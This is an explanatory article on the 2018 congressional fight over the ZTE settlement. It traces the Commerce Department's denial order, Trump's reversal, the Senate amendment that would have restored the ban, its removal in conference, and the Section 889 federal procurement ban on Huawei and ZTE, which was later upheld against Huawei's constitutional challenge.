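# The 2018 congressional fight over the ZTE deal and the Section 889 procurement ban

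## The penalties on ZTE and the deal that lifted them

ZTE is a partly state-owned Chinese company that makes phones and telephone network equipment. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred it from receiving American goods and technology for seven years because it had lied to the government while on probation for illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Three months later, after President Donald Trump stepped in, the department lifted the ban in return for new penalties and outside monitoring. A bipartisan group of senators tried to undo the deal through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law. Their amendment would have restored the export ban on ZTE and stopped federal agencies from buying equipment made by ZTE or its Chinese rival Huawei. House and Senate negotiators dropped the export ban but kept the purchasing ban, which became Section 889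 of the law Trump signed that August.

The penalty clause would have overturned an agreement that Trump had personally ordered, during trade talks with China. The procurement clause left the agreement in place and limited only what the government and its contractors could buy and use. It also addressed an espionage risk that intelligence chiefs had publicly warned about two months before the ban. These differences probably explain most of why only the procurement clause became law.

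### The Iran case and the 2017 settlement

From January 2010 to April 2016, ZTE conspired to supply telephone networks built around American equipment and software to Iranian customers, some tied to the Iranian government. The sales broke the US embargo and brought ZTE hundreds of millions of dollars in contracts, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017). ZTE also made 283 shipments of controlled goods to North Korea, knowing they were illegal.

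ZTE made matters worse by covering up its business with Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, began investigating in 2012. ZTE assured investigators that it had stopped shipping to Iran that March, but its senior managers met in November 2013 and planned to resume. In early 2016, a 13-member team inside the company destroyed or sanitized records of the later Iran business and deleted its own emails every night.

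ZTE settled in March 2017, admitting 380 violations and accepting $1.19 billion in penalties, divided among the Commerce, Justice and Treasury departments. It paid $892 million. BIS suspended the remaining $300 million for a seven-year probation period, along with a seven-year denial order, which would bar ZTE from receiving goods and technology subject to US export rules. BIS could put the order into force if ZTE broke the terms, for instance by making another false statement.

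### The false statements and the ban

ZTE's probation failed because the company made false statements about disciplining staff. In letters of November 30, 2016, and July 20, 2017, ZTE assured the government that it had punished, or would punish, employees who took part in the violations, with reprimands and smaller bonuses. BIS asked for proof in February 2018, and ZTE then admitted that the letters were false. It had sent none of the promised reprimands until about a month after BIS's request, and all but one of these employees had received their 2016 bonuses.

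Counts of those employees differ. BIS wrote of 39 employees and officials, while Bartz and Becker of Reuters reported 35. The gap probably reflects four officials whose dismissals were covered by the criminal plea agreement and whom BIS left out of its findings.

ZTE's lawyers argued that the company could not have meant to lie, because it would not have risked a denial order that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending letters and reducing bonuses. They asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to wait for an internal investigation. Richard Majauskas, the acting assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, rejected the request in the BIS *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018). He wrote that ZTE had taken reckless risks throughout the federal investigation, so the recklessness of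 this one did not show that the company hadn't meant to lie. He also wrote that collecting the suspended $300 million fine instead was unlikely to make ZTE truthful, since $892 million had not. He activated the denial order on April 15, 2018, to run until March 13, 2025.

The department announced the ban the next day. *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018) described it as a regulatory action "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions", a position that lasted four weeks.

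### Why losing American parts could close the company

The denial order barred ZTE from buying, receiving, using or even negotiating for any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which cover American exports and the resale of American goods abroad. It also barred anyone else from sending ZTE such an item, financing the purchase, or using American goods to repair equipment that ZTE already owned. ZTE therefore could not get around the order by buying American chips through a distributor in a third country. *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018), from the law firm Wiley, notes that the ban covered even common off-the-shelf components and commercial software.

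Estimates of how much ZTE bought from American suppliers vary with what they measure. An analysis on the legal site JD Supra put the American share at 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products. FreightWaves' *ZTE spared from U.S. export ban* put it at roughly 60 percent of the materials and components in ZTE's smartphones. Both figures understate the dependence, because the products could not work without these parts. ZTE's phones ran on American chips and the Android operating system, and its fiber-optic networks also needed American components (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018). The suppliers included Qualcomm for semiconductors and Lumentum for optical chips (Fortune, 2018).

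A phone with three-quarters of its parts but no processor cannot be sold, so one missing component idles the whole production line, its workers, and the suppliers of every other part. Engineers can design around a missing chip, but redesigning the product takes time. ZTE had only its existing stock to use in the meantime, and Fortune (2018) reported that it ran out within weeks. On May 9, ZTE's chairman, Yin Yimin, told investors in the company's *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its major operating activities had ceased but that it still had sufficient cash.

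A company with enough cash can pay a fine and keep operating, as ZTE did in 2017. Under the denial order, however, no supplier could lawfully sell ZTE American parts at any price, and without processors ZTE could not keep its roughly 75,000 employees working. A ban on government purchases takes away one customer, the federal government, but leaves the company free to buy American chips and sell to everyone else. ZTE could have lost every federal sale and still had work for its employees.

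### Trump's reversal and the June 2018 settlement

ZTE asked BIS to lift the April ban, and Chinese officials repeated the request in trade talks with the United States. On May 13, Trump tweeted that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business fast" (Trump, 2018). "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote, adding that he had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. Four hours later he posted that the trade negotiations were going well. The president was now treating an enforcement case as part of his dealings with China.

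ZTE and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) signed a new agreement on June 7. The *Superseding Settlement Agreement* set a civil penalty of $1.761 billion, including $361 million that ZTE had paid BIS in 2017. News reports loosely called the remaining $1.4 billion a fine. ZTE had to pay $1 billion of it within 60 days and place the other $400 million in escrow at an American bank within 90 days. BIS could take the escrowed money if ZTE broke the terms at any point in the next ten years; otherwise, ZTE would not have to pay that part.

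The June 2018 settlement also gave ZTE 30 days to replace its entire board and that of its subsidiary ZTE Kangxun. In that time, ZTE also had to dismiss everyone at or above the rank of senior vice president, and any other executive responsible for the misconduct, unless BIS granted an exemption. BIS would choose a special compliance coordinator, paid by ZTE, to serve for ten years with a staff of at least six. The coordinator would have full access to ZTE's personnel, books and records on export compliance and would report equally to ZTE's leadership and to BIS. ZTE accepted a new denial order, suspended for ten years, and gave up its right to an administrative appeal if BIS activated it.

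ZTE paid the $1 billion in June and made the escrow deposit in July. On July 13 Majauskas, who had signed the ban, ended it by signing the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018), which confirmed both payments. In August BIS picked Roscoe Howard, a former US attorney for the District of Columbia, as coordinator (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018).

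### The arguments over the deal

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross defended the settlement as tougher than anything BIS had imposed before. In a statement printed in RCR Wireless' *Commerce Department confirms terms of ZTE deal*, he put ZTE's total penalties across both settlements at $2.29 billion. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," he told CNBC, as quoted in Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018). When the ban ended, he cited the suspended denial order, the escrow, and a compliance team answerable to his department as safeguards in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion Penalty* (2018).

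Two of those three had close precedents in the 2017 settlement, which also threatened ZTE with a denial order and a large payment but had not stopped it from lying. The new terms were stronger in some ways. The $400 million was already in a bank, whereas ZTE might never have had to pay the earlier $300 million. The probation was longer, and ZTE had to remove the executives who had presided over the false letters. The coordinator mattered most, because BIS had discovered the 2016 and 2017 lies only by asking ZTE for documents, and a coordinator with access to the company's files could check them without waiting for it to respond.

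Hogan Gidley, a White House deputy press secretary, also said the penalties would make ZTE pay and give the government oversight "without undue harm to American suppliers and their workers", according to FreightWaves' *White House aims to bar Congress' ZTE deal block*. He raised a constitutional objection as well, saying the administration wanted a final defense bill that respected the separation of powers. Trump pointed out that ZTE bought a large share of its parts from American companies, according to IR Global's *Export Ban on Chinese Company to be Lifted in Light of Fine*.

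Axios' *Behind Congress's cave on penalizing ZTE* reported that Trump's defenders in Congress also did not want to undercut him during the trade negotiations. North Korea may also have influenced the decision, since Trump met its leader, Kim Jong Un, in Singapore five days after ZTE signed the deal. The evidence for that link is mostly the timing. In its July announcement, the Commerce Department mentioned North Korea only as a destination for ZTE's illegal shipments.

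Critics thought the deal was poor diplomacy too. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who once led the Commerce Department's work on high-tech trade with China, told Axios that the United States had received nothing in return. He said it could obviously have asked China to approve Qualcomm's merger with the chipmaker NXP, which was then awaiting a decision from regulators in Beijing. Brian Fleming, a trade lawyer and former Justice Department counsel, worried that lawyers could no longer be sure a settlement with the government would hold, since the president might undo it with a tweet. He also worried that companies might take penalties less seriously after seeing another company's government negotiate to have one lifted.

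The senators put national security first. Their letter, published on July 13, the day the ban ended, in the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Urge NDAA Conferees to Include ZTE Ban* (2018), cited ZTE's repeated export violations and the testimony of six intelligence chiefs that February. The director of national intelligence and the heads of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had appeared together on February 13 at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing on Worldwide Threats* (2018). Kinney's *Intelligence chiefs blast Huawei in Senate testimony* (2018) reported that FBI Director Christopher Wray warned against letting companies "beholden to foreign governments that don't share our values" gain power inside American networks. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican,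 asked for a show of hands on whether any of the six would recommend Huawei or ZTE products, according to SC Media's *U.S. intel officials*, or whether they would use them, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Cotton Presses Intelligence Community Members on Alleged Huawei Espionage*. In both accounts, none of the six raised a hand.

The chiefs offered to say more in a closed session, so the public heard their judgment but not the evidence for it. UPI (2018) reported that Huawei said it posed no greater risk than any other vendor because they all shared the same global supply chains, while ZTE said it followed American law and worked with carriers on strict testing. Even if accepted in full, the testimony supports the procurement clause better than the penalty clause. Wray was worried about whose equipment is inside American networks, and a purchasing ban directly addresses part of that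 problem. The denial order punished ZTE for sales to Iran and North Korea and for lying about disciplining employees. It would have reduced the risk of spying only by crippling the company.

### How a defense bill becomes law

The senators chose the NDAA because Congress reliably passes it. Fiscal year 2025 was the 64th in a row with a defense authorization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Work starts after the president sends Congress a budget request, normally in February. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees hold hearings, and each then writes and amends its own bill. Each chamber debates and amends its version on the floor, where the Senate may need 60 votes to end debate. Members of both chambers, most of them from the two committees, then meet in conference to combine the two versions. The House and Senate vote on the combined text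 but cannot amend it, so a member who objects to what the negotiators removed can only accept the result or vote against the whole defense bill. If both chambers approve it, the bill goes to the president to sign or veto. In 2018 the House passed its version on May 24, two weeks before ZTE signed the June settlement, so the Senate floor was lawmakers' first chance to use the bill to respond to the deal.

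## How the Senate amendment would have restored the ban

### The Banking Committee's first attempt

Senators tried to protect the ban before there was a ZTE deal. On May 22, nine days after Trump's tweet about ZTE, the Senate Banking Committee voted 23–2 for a provision to limit the president's power to ease the company's penalties, proposed by Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat. Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, had promised veto-proof action from Congress, according to PJ Media's *Senate Committee Overwhelming Votes to Block Trump from Saving Chinese Telecom Giant* (2018). In an interview WKNO FM (2018) carried the next day, Van Hollen said the big concern was that Trump was trading away national security to get something else from China.

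The committee attached the provision to a bill on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. That bill was being added to the NDAA, and within days Van Hollen's provision was in the defense bill as Section 1727. It barred the Executive Office of the President from modifying any civil penalty, including a denial order, that the government had imposed on a Chinese telecom company for breaking export control or sanctions law. The restriction would end 30 days after the president certified to Congress that the company had obeyed American law for a year and was fully cooperating with investigators. The full text is in *Van Hollen Secures Language in Bipartisan Banking Bill* (Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen, 2018).

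A rule against changing penalties protects only the penalties in force when the rule becomes law. Trump signed the defense bill on August 13, a month after BIS had ended ZTE's denial order. By then the only ZTE penalties in force were those in the June 2018 settlement, so the provision would have preserved the deal that its author opposed. Roll Call also reported that the provision would have had no effect on the lifting of the ban.

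The administration's lawyers could also have argued that the provision's wording did not bind BIS at all. BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, not to the Executive Office of the President, which consists of the White House staff and the president's advisory offices.

### What Amendment 2514 required

After ZTE signed the settlement, Van Hollen and Tom Cotton fixed both problems in a new amendment, numbered 2514. Rubio, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, Richard Blumenthal, Susan Collins and Bill Nelson cosponsored it, bringing the group to four Democrats and three Republicans. The amendment replaced Section 1727 with the penalty clause and the procurement clause, and became Section 6702 of the bill that the Senate passed. *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, from Senator Chris Van Hollen's office, gives the wording.

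The penalty clause used the Banking Committee's rule but applied it to every "Federal official", which clearly included BIS staff. It left the two conditions for certification and the 30-day wait unchanged. Because the rule covered all Chinese telecom companies, it would also have protected any future export penalty on Huawei.

The new part dealt only with ZTE and identified the April 15 denial order by title and date. If anyone suspended that order, or reduced or eliminated its penalties, before the defense bill became law, the order or the penalties would have returned on the day of enactment. BIS would not have had to find a new violation or sign anything. Any later change to the penalties would have required a presidential certification.

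If the clause had become law with the rest of the bill on August 13, 2018, the denial order would have taken effect again that day, and American companies would again have had to stop supplying ZTE. If Trump had certified ZTE's good conduct that day, BIS could have changed the order as early as September 12. Without a certification, the order would have run to its original end date in March 2025. The clause did not provide for returning the money that ZTE had paid or placed in escrow to have the order lifted.

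Even the shortest version of the revived ban could have hurt ZTE, whose main operations had stopped within 24 days under the spring ban. ZTE would have been better prepared in August, though, because it could have stockpiled American parts during the month without a ban.

### Whether ZTE could have met the conditions

ZTE might have passed the one-year test almost immediately. The last false statement in BIS's case was the letter of July 20, 2017, so by August 13, 2018, ZTE could show a year without a new one. But ZTE left the letter uncorrected until BIS asked for proof in February 2018, and a stricter reading could count the year from then, which would move the earliest certification into 2019. The condition also covered every American law, not just export law, so an unrelated offense could have disqualified the company.

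The amendment did not specify when the year began. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), Schumer told the Senate that the amendment would prevent relief for ZTE for "at least a year". That is true only if the year started around the time the bill became law, which the text did not require.

Trump would have decided whether ZTE had met the clause's conditions. The clause set no standard of proof and required no finding from a court or from BIS. Two committees in each chamber would have received his certification, but they could not have rejected it. They could have used the 30 days to hold hearings or start work on another law, which Trump could have vetoed. He wanted ZTE back in business, so the main deterrent would have been the embarrassment of vouching for a company that had lied to the government. The clause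 was probably closer to a delay of uncertain length than to a permanent ban.

The amendment's sponsors wanted different things from it. Rubio said he had fought to put ZTE out of business, according to *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018), though the certification gave the company a way to survive. Van Hollen talked mostly about ZTE's repeated violations and about Trump putting Chinese jobs ahead of American security. In *Van Hollen, Cotton Applaud Inclusion of ZTE Amendment in NDAA*, from the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen, Cotton said the amendment would keep Americans' private information away from the Chinese Communist Party, which is an argument for the procurement clause.

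The denial order restricted what ZTE could buy from Americans, not what it could sell to them. Schumer confused the two when he told the Senate that the settlement let ZTE keep selling its products in the United States, where he said they gave China a way to spy.

### The procurement clause

The amendment's other half replaced Section 891, a narrower purchasing ban already in the bill, with one that covered every executive agency. Starting 180 days after enactment, agencies could not buy equipment, systems or services that used Huawei or ZTE equipment as a "substantial or essential component" or as critical technology. Agencies could not spend loan or grant money on them either. After three years, agencies also could not sign contracts with companies that used such systems themselves. The secretary of defense, after consulting the director of national intelligence or the head of the FBI,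 could extend the ban to other companies that he reasonably believed had ties to the Chinese government.

The purchasing ban exempted services that connected to another company's network, such as phone roaming, and equipment that could neither route user data nor make it visible. The procurement clause did not depend on the denial order, so Congress could delete the penalty clause without affecting the purchasing ban.

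### Getting into a bill that Trump would sign

Trump could have vetoed a separate bill to restore the ban without losing anything he wanted, and its sponsors would then have needed two-thirds of both chambers to override him. To veto the NDAA, he would have had to reject a $716 billion defense bill with the largest military pay raise in ten years. James Inhofe, the Oklahoma Republican who managed the bill in John McCain's absence, described the general tactic on June 14. According to the Congressional Record, he told the Senate that everyone knows the defense bill will pass, so "it is where you put an amendment that is very difficult to pass". He said he would do the same, though not if it kept other senators' amendments from being considered.

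The ZTE amendment entered the bill through a managers' package, a batch of amendments that the senators in charge of a bill clear with both parties. On June 11, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said staff had worked all weekend on a package they thought the Senate could accept unanimously. That evening Inhofe called up a substitute amendment, which replaced the bill's entire text. He announced that it now included 45 other amendments, among them Cotton's ZTE amendment, number 2514, according to the Senate Press Gallery (2018).

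Several news accounts give the impression that the Senate voted on the ZTE amendment itself. Inside U.S. Trade's *ZTE amendment attached to defense bill* reported that the Senate approved the amendment on Monday, June 11. WHYY's *Senators move to reverse Trump’s deal lifting sanctions on China’s ZTE* said it passed despite late lobbying by Wilbur Ross. Tomás (2018), in *US Senate approves bill reinstating ban on ZTE*, wrote that senators voted to include the amendment, then gave the 85–10 result for the whole bill.

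The official record lists no such vote. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2018) shows one recorded vote on June 11, on whether to begin debating the defense bill. The four recorded votes on June 14 were on other matters or the bill as a whole. The vote numbers allow for two more votes between those days, which appear to be the ones Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont later described, on low-yield nuclear weapons and the detention of American citizens.

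| Date (2018) | What senators voted on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 22 | Van Hollen's provision, in the Banking Committee | 23–2 |
| June 11 | Beginning debate on the defense bill | 91–4 |
| June 14 | Ending debate on the substitute, which contained the ZTE amendment | 83–14 |
| June 14 | Adopting the substitute | Voice vote |
| June 18 | Waiving a budget objection to the substitute | 81–14 |
| June 18 | Passing the defense bill | 85–10 |

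The final 85–10 vote for the bill is weak evidence of support for the ZTE amendment, although the four lead sponsors said afterward that they were "heartened that both parties made it clear" that jobs and security came first, according to a statement from Senator Tom Cotton's office. Bernie Sanders of Vermont said he would vote no because of the size of the military budget and the lack of debate on amendments, according to the Congressional Record. Leahy voted for the bill despite objecting to its nuclear and detention policies. David Perdue, a Georgia Republican who publicly opposed the ZTE provision, voted on June 14 to end debate on the substitute that contained it.

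The vote does show that few senators, if any, disliked the ZTE amendment enough to oppose the defense bill over it. The amendment's inclusion in the managers' package suggests that leaders of both parties expected no one to hold up the bill over it either. The committee's 23–2 vote is better evidence of senators' views on ZTE because it was on a ZTE provision alone. That provision only limited future changes, so the vote shows that most committee members were willing to restrain Trump before he made a deal, but not whether they would cancel one that ZTE had already paid for.

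### The White House objection

The administration had been lobbying against the senators since May. Ross and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin went to Capitol Hill that month and argued that punishing ZTE could hurt both the trade talks and Trump's summit with Kim Jong Un, according to the Bend Bulletin's *GOP bows to White House on ZTE limits* (2018). Their argument is more direct evidence that the administration connected ZTE's case with North Korea than the timing of the settlement is.

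After Hogan Gidley's first public complaint about the separation of powers, the White House put its objection in writing on June 26. The Hill's *White House ‘strongly objects’ to Senate defense bill’s ZTE provision* quotes the White House as saying it "strongly objects" to Section 6702 because the section would disturb the "traditional allocation of powers" between Congress and the executive branch. This appeal to custom is milder than calling the section unconstitutional. Perdue had gone further in early June, when he said the provision would "trample on the separation of powers" and weaken the administration's negotiating position.

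The sponsors had a good answer to the constitutional point, because the president's power over exports comes largely from Congress, which can therefore set conditions on how he uses it. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. BIS could penalize ZTE because of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the statutory basis for penalties under the export regulations (Holland & Knight, *Congress Significantly Increases Civil and Criminal Penalties for Export and Sanctions Violations*, 2007). Congress had raised those penalties in 2007. On the day of the White House statement, the House was considering a bill with a section on the president's authority over export controls (Congressional Record, 2018).

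Senators did not apply this principle consistently. On June 14, Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania tried to require congressional approval of new CFIUS regulations, arguing that lawmakers should take responsibility for the power they delegate. Perdue voted to advance Toomey's amendment, but all seven sponsors of the ZTE amendment voted against it. Their views of ZTE, or of the particular regulations, seem to have mattered more than a general theory of the separation of powers.

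The objection is stronger against the part of Section 6702 that would have reopened ZTE's case. Congress normally writes the rules, and the executive branch decides how to enforce them against a particular company and when to settle. Here Congress would have revived an order against a single company that had already settled and paid. Still, the president could have ended the revived order by making a certification, so the clause would have left him a good deal of control.

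The White House also argued that export penalties are meant to make companies change their behavior, and that a "statutory bar on relief" would remove their reason to do so. The phrase overstates the clause's effect, since a company could still earn relief with a year of lawful conduct. But if Congress had restored the ban after ZTE had met the terms for lifting it, without any new offense, the next company in ZTE's position would have had less reason to settle.

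The Hill and Inside Defense both reported that the White House did not threaten a veto, and it supported a purchasing ban as long as agencies had some flexibility in applying it. Its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2018) had already endorsed "ultimate passage" of a defense bill on June 11. The sponsors' plan worked to the extent that Trump was unwilling to threaten the whole bill over ZTE, but he did not need to. The House version had no penalty clause, and the day after the vote, Zengerle and Stone (2018) warned in *Senate passes defense bill, battle looms with Trump over China's ZTE* that the provision could have a difficult path if he lobbied the Republicans who controlled both chambers.

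## What the House and Senate negotiators removed and what they kept

On the night of July 19, 2018, six days after BIS lifted the ban on ZTE, House and Senate negotiators agreed to leave the June 2018 settlement in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump’s deal with China’s ZTE untouched*. They removed the penalty clause from the defense bill and kept a ban on federal purchases, which covered more companies than the Senate had named.

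### How the three texts differed

The House bill had its own purchasing ban, Section 880, which named Huawei, ZTE, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and the two-way radio maker Hytera. The table uses the dates in the Senate amendment, the negotiators' explanation and the final text, the last two as reprinted in Wifcon's *Prohibition on Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment*.

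| | House Section 880 | Senate Section 6702 | Final Section 889 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies named | Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision, Dahua | Huawei, ZTE | Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision, Dahua |
| Who can add companies | Head of the relevant agency | Secretary of defense | Secretary of defense |
| Penalty clause | No | Yes | No |
| Agencies must stop buying the equipment | By January 1, 2021 | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
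| Agencies must stop contracting with its users | By January 1, 2021 | Three years after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Waivers | Negotiators mention none | Negotiators mention none | One-time agency waiver of up to two years; separate waiver by the director of national intelligence |
| Help for affected businesses | Negotiators mention none | Negotiators mention none | Priority for funding and technical support to replace equipment |

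The negotiators wrote that "the House recedes with an amendment", meaning that the House formally gave up its own version and accepted the Senate's Section 6702 with changes. The amendment removed the penalty clause, which was the only part of the Senate's text that would have affected the settlement, but kept the House's list of five companies.

The ban is narrower for Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, the three companies that the House added. It covers their equipment only when it is used for public safety, the security of government buildings, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security purposes. A revised conference report, number 115-874, corrected Hikvision's name.

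Compared with the Senate's version, the new dates gave agencies about six more months to stop buying the equipment but gave contractors a year less to stop using it. The waivers provided some of the flexibility the White House had requested. The negotiators also stressed the need to help rural phone companies and public safety organizations replace their equipment. Section 889 required agencies to give this work priority within "available funding", so it provided no new money.

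### Why the penalty clause came out

The negotiators described their changes but gave no reasons for them. Lawmakers and congressional aides gave reporters four: pressure from the White House, a constitutional objection, a trade for another bill, and the cost.

The evidence for White House pressure is the strongest. *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* cites several congressional sources who described heavy lobbying. Fox Business' *Congress abandons bid to reverse Trump deal with ZTE* cites another who said the administration had told lawmakers that the clause would tie its hands. The Washington Examiner's *Republicans stripped ZTE penalties from defense bill, Chuck Schumer says* quotes a Republican aide as saying that the White House had "pressured House Republicans". These sources were all anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one outlet. But the White House had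 already objected to the clause in public, so there is little doubt that it lobbied. It is less clear whether the negotiators would have kept the clause without the lobbying.

Two of the sponsors also blamed corporate lobbying. Van Hollen told the Senate that ZTE had spent $1.3 million on lobbying in a couple of months, according to the Congressional Record. Rubio said Qualcomm, ZTE's largest chip supplier, had lobbied to save its customer and probably hoped that China would then approve its purchase of NXP. Qualcomm abandoned that purchase just after the negotiators dropped the clause. Neither senator named a negotiator whom the companies had persuaded.

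The only source for the constitutional explanation is an unnamed aide, who told Fox Business that Mac Thornberry, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, saw the clause as a separation-of-powers issue. The aide also said the negotiators thought the Senate had inserted Congress too far into the administration's decisions. Thornberry had the power to act on this view, which matched the White House's formal objection. The negotiators also gave Trump more freedom elsewhere in the bill. Senator Bob Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, complained that they had expanded the president's power to waive certain sanctions on Russia and weakened Congress's right to review those decisions.

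The negotiators were less careful about presidential power elsewhere in the bill. When Trump signed it, the White House issued a statement raising constitutional concerns about roughly 50 other sections. Thornberry may have thought that reopening a settled case against one company was worse than anything in those sections, or he may simply have agreed with the White House about ZTE and found the constitutional argument convenient.

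Rubio said his colleagues had traded the clause for a stronger law on CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments. "They had to cave on #ZTE in order to get it," he tweeted. The Republican aide who spoke to the Washington Examiner described the same trade. The timing is consistent with their account, since Mnuchin and Republican lawmakers reached a deal on CFIUS on July 17, two days before the negotiators dropped the ZTE clause.

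The White House also wanted the CFIUS bill, so it is hard to see what it would have given up in this trade. Mike Crapo, the Idaho Republican who chaired the Banking Committee, thanked the Treasury Department for its "technical expertise and leadership" on the bill, which his committee had approved 25–0. The administration may have conceded some disputed details, but neither Rubio nor the aide said which.

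### How a budget estimate could block the ban

Cost is the only explanation that a negotiator defended on the record. The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how bills would change federal spending and revenue, lists a preliminary estimate of Amendment 2514 dated June 12, the day after the amendment entered the Senate bill. According to Inside Defense, the estimate assumed that the government would return any money ZTE had paid before the bill became law, and that ZTE would be less likely to pay later penalties.

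Restoring the export ban would have cost almost nothing to administer, but budget rules treat a loss of expected revenue much like new spending. If a bill would make the government lose $1.3 billion it expects from ZTE, negotiators have to find savings elsewhere or get around the rules. Any senator can object to a bill that breaks the rules, and setting the objection aside takes 60 votes. The purchasing ban did not create this problem because it did not affect ZTE's payments.

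The $1.3 billion figure comes from anonymous congressional sources in *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China’s ZTE*. It is close to the $1.4 billion that ZTE had paid or placed in escrow. Senator Jack Reed, one of the negotiators, told the Senate that they would have needed to find about a billion dollars, and that it could come only from military programs, such as troop numbers or new equipment. The anonymous sources said it would have come from retirement, health or other benefits.

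CBO seems to have assumed that the government would refund ZTE's payment if ZTE lost what it had paid for, although the penalty clause did not order a refund. The sponsors could have tried to avoid the cost by adding a line letting the government keep the money, but ZTE would then have had good reason to complain that the government had taken its payment and broken the deal.

One congressional source accepted that CBO's estimate was unfavorable but said that there were ways to find the money, and that Democrats hadn't fought very hard and "were happy to use CBO as cover". The Senate's conduct in June supports this view. Six days after CBO's estimate, senators waived a budget objection to the defense bill with the ZTE amendment in it. The vote shows that a large majority could get past a budget rule for a bill it wanted, though it did not produce the missing billion dollars.

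The four explanations are compatible, because different people could have had different reasons. The White House may have found Thornberry easy to persuade, and Mnuchin could have raised ZTE while negotiating over CFIUS. The cost helps explain why Reed, who told the Senate he would not defend Trump's decision on ZTE, still accepted the result. White House opposition was probably the most important factor, since Republicans controlled both chambers and Congress could have dealt with the cost if its leaders had wanted the ban.

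### The sponsors' reactions and the final votes

Van Hollen called the outcome "weak and shameful", and Schumer accused congressional Republicans of acting at Trump's behest. An unnamed Republican worried that Democrats and hawkish Republicans might together defeat the defense bill, but the final text passed by wide margins, 359–54 in the House on July 26 and 87–10 in the Senate on August 1.

Six of the ZTE amendment's seven sponsors, including Cotton, Van Hollen and Schumer, voted for the bill without it. Only Rubio voted no. He told the Senate that this was the first defense authorization bill he had opposed in nearly eight years there. Van Hollen said the bill was "in all other respects" a really good one. The sponsors had gotten their amendment through the Senate as part of a must-pass bill, which also made it hard for them to resist its removal.

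Rubio also conceded that the fine and the outside monitors would have been enough for him if the case had been only about sanctions. But he objected that ZTE could help China spy through American networks, and that neither a fine nor new board members would prevent this. Reed replied that the negotiators had dealt with the risk by banning purchases of ZTE and Huawei equipment. The ban covered the government and its contractors, but an American phone company with no federal contracts could still buy ZTE equipment with its own money.

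### Huawei's constitutional challenge

Trump's signing statement did not object to Section 889, but Huawei sued on March 6, 2019, to overturn it. The company's main argument was that the law was a bill of attainder, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Huawei v. United States* (2019). The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that declare a particular person or group guilty and punish them without a trial.

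Huawei said in its complaint that before banning a company the law did not name, the secretary of defense must reasonably believe it has ties to the Chinese government, but that Huawei would stay under the ban even if officials found it had no such ties. The company also argued that Congress had denied it due process and had taken over work that belongs to the other branches.

Judge Amos Mazzant of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas rejected Huawei's challenge on February 18, 2020, in *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. et al v. United States of America*. A law is a bill of attainder only if it both singles someone out and punishes them. The government accepted that Section 889 singled out Huawei, so the case depended on whether the purchasing ban was a punishment. Mazzant considered whether the ban resembled punishments that legislatures had used in the past, whether it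 reasonably served some other purpose, and whether Congress had meant to punish.

Punishments imposed by legislatures in the past included execution, banishment and exclusion from a profession. Huawei said Congress had labeled it disloyal, excluded it from its profession and tried to banish it from the country. Mazzant relied on a 2018 appeals court decision that upheld a similar ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, and compared that ban to "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". Huawei could still sell to private customers in the United States and in the 169 other countries and regions where it did business.

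The comparison works well for Part A, which bars agencies from buying the equipment, but less well for Part B, which bars them from contracting with companies that use it. Under Part B, the government is like a customer who stops buying from a shop and also refuses to deal with the shop's other customers. Mazzant acknowledged that the Kaspersky law had no such rule, but answered that Section 889 was narrower in other ways, such as its exemption for equipment that cannot route or reveal user data.

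Mazzant accepted the government's explanation that the law was meant to protect federal agencies, contractors and grant recipients from Chinese spying. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee had concluded that Huawei and ZTE could not be trusted to be free of foreign state influence, although it did not find that Huawei had done anything wrong. Huawei suggested testing its equipment instead of banning it, but the committee had already rejected testing because an incomplete or flawed test could create a false sense of security. Mazzant wrote that Congress did not have to choose the mildest option, as long as the burden was not so excessive that the security purpose looked like a pretext.

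Huawei also complained that the ban was permanent. Mazzant replied that the director of national intelligence could waive it and that Congress reexamined the defense law every year. The second point is weak because Section 889 stays in force unless Congress changes it.

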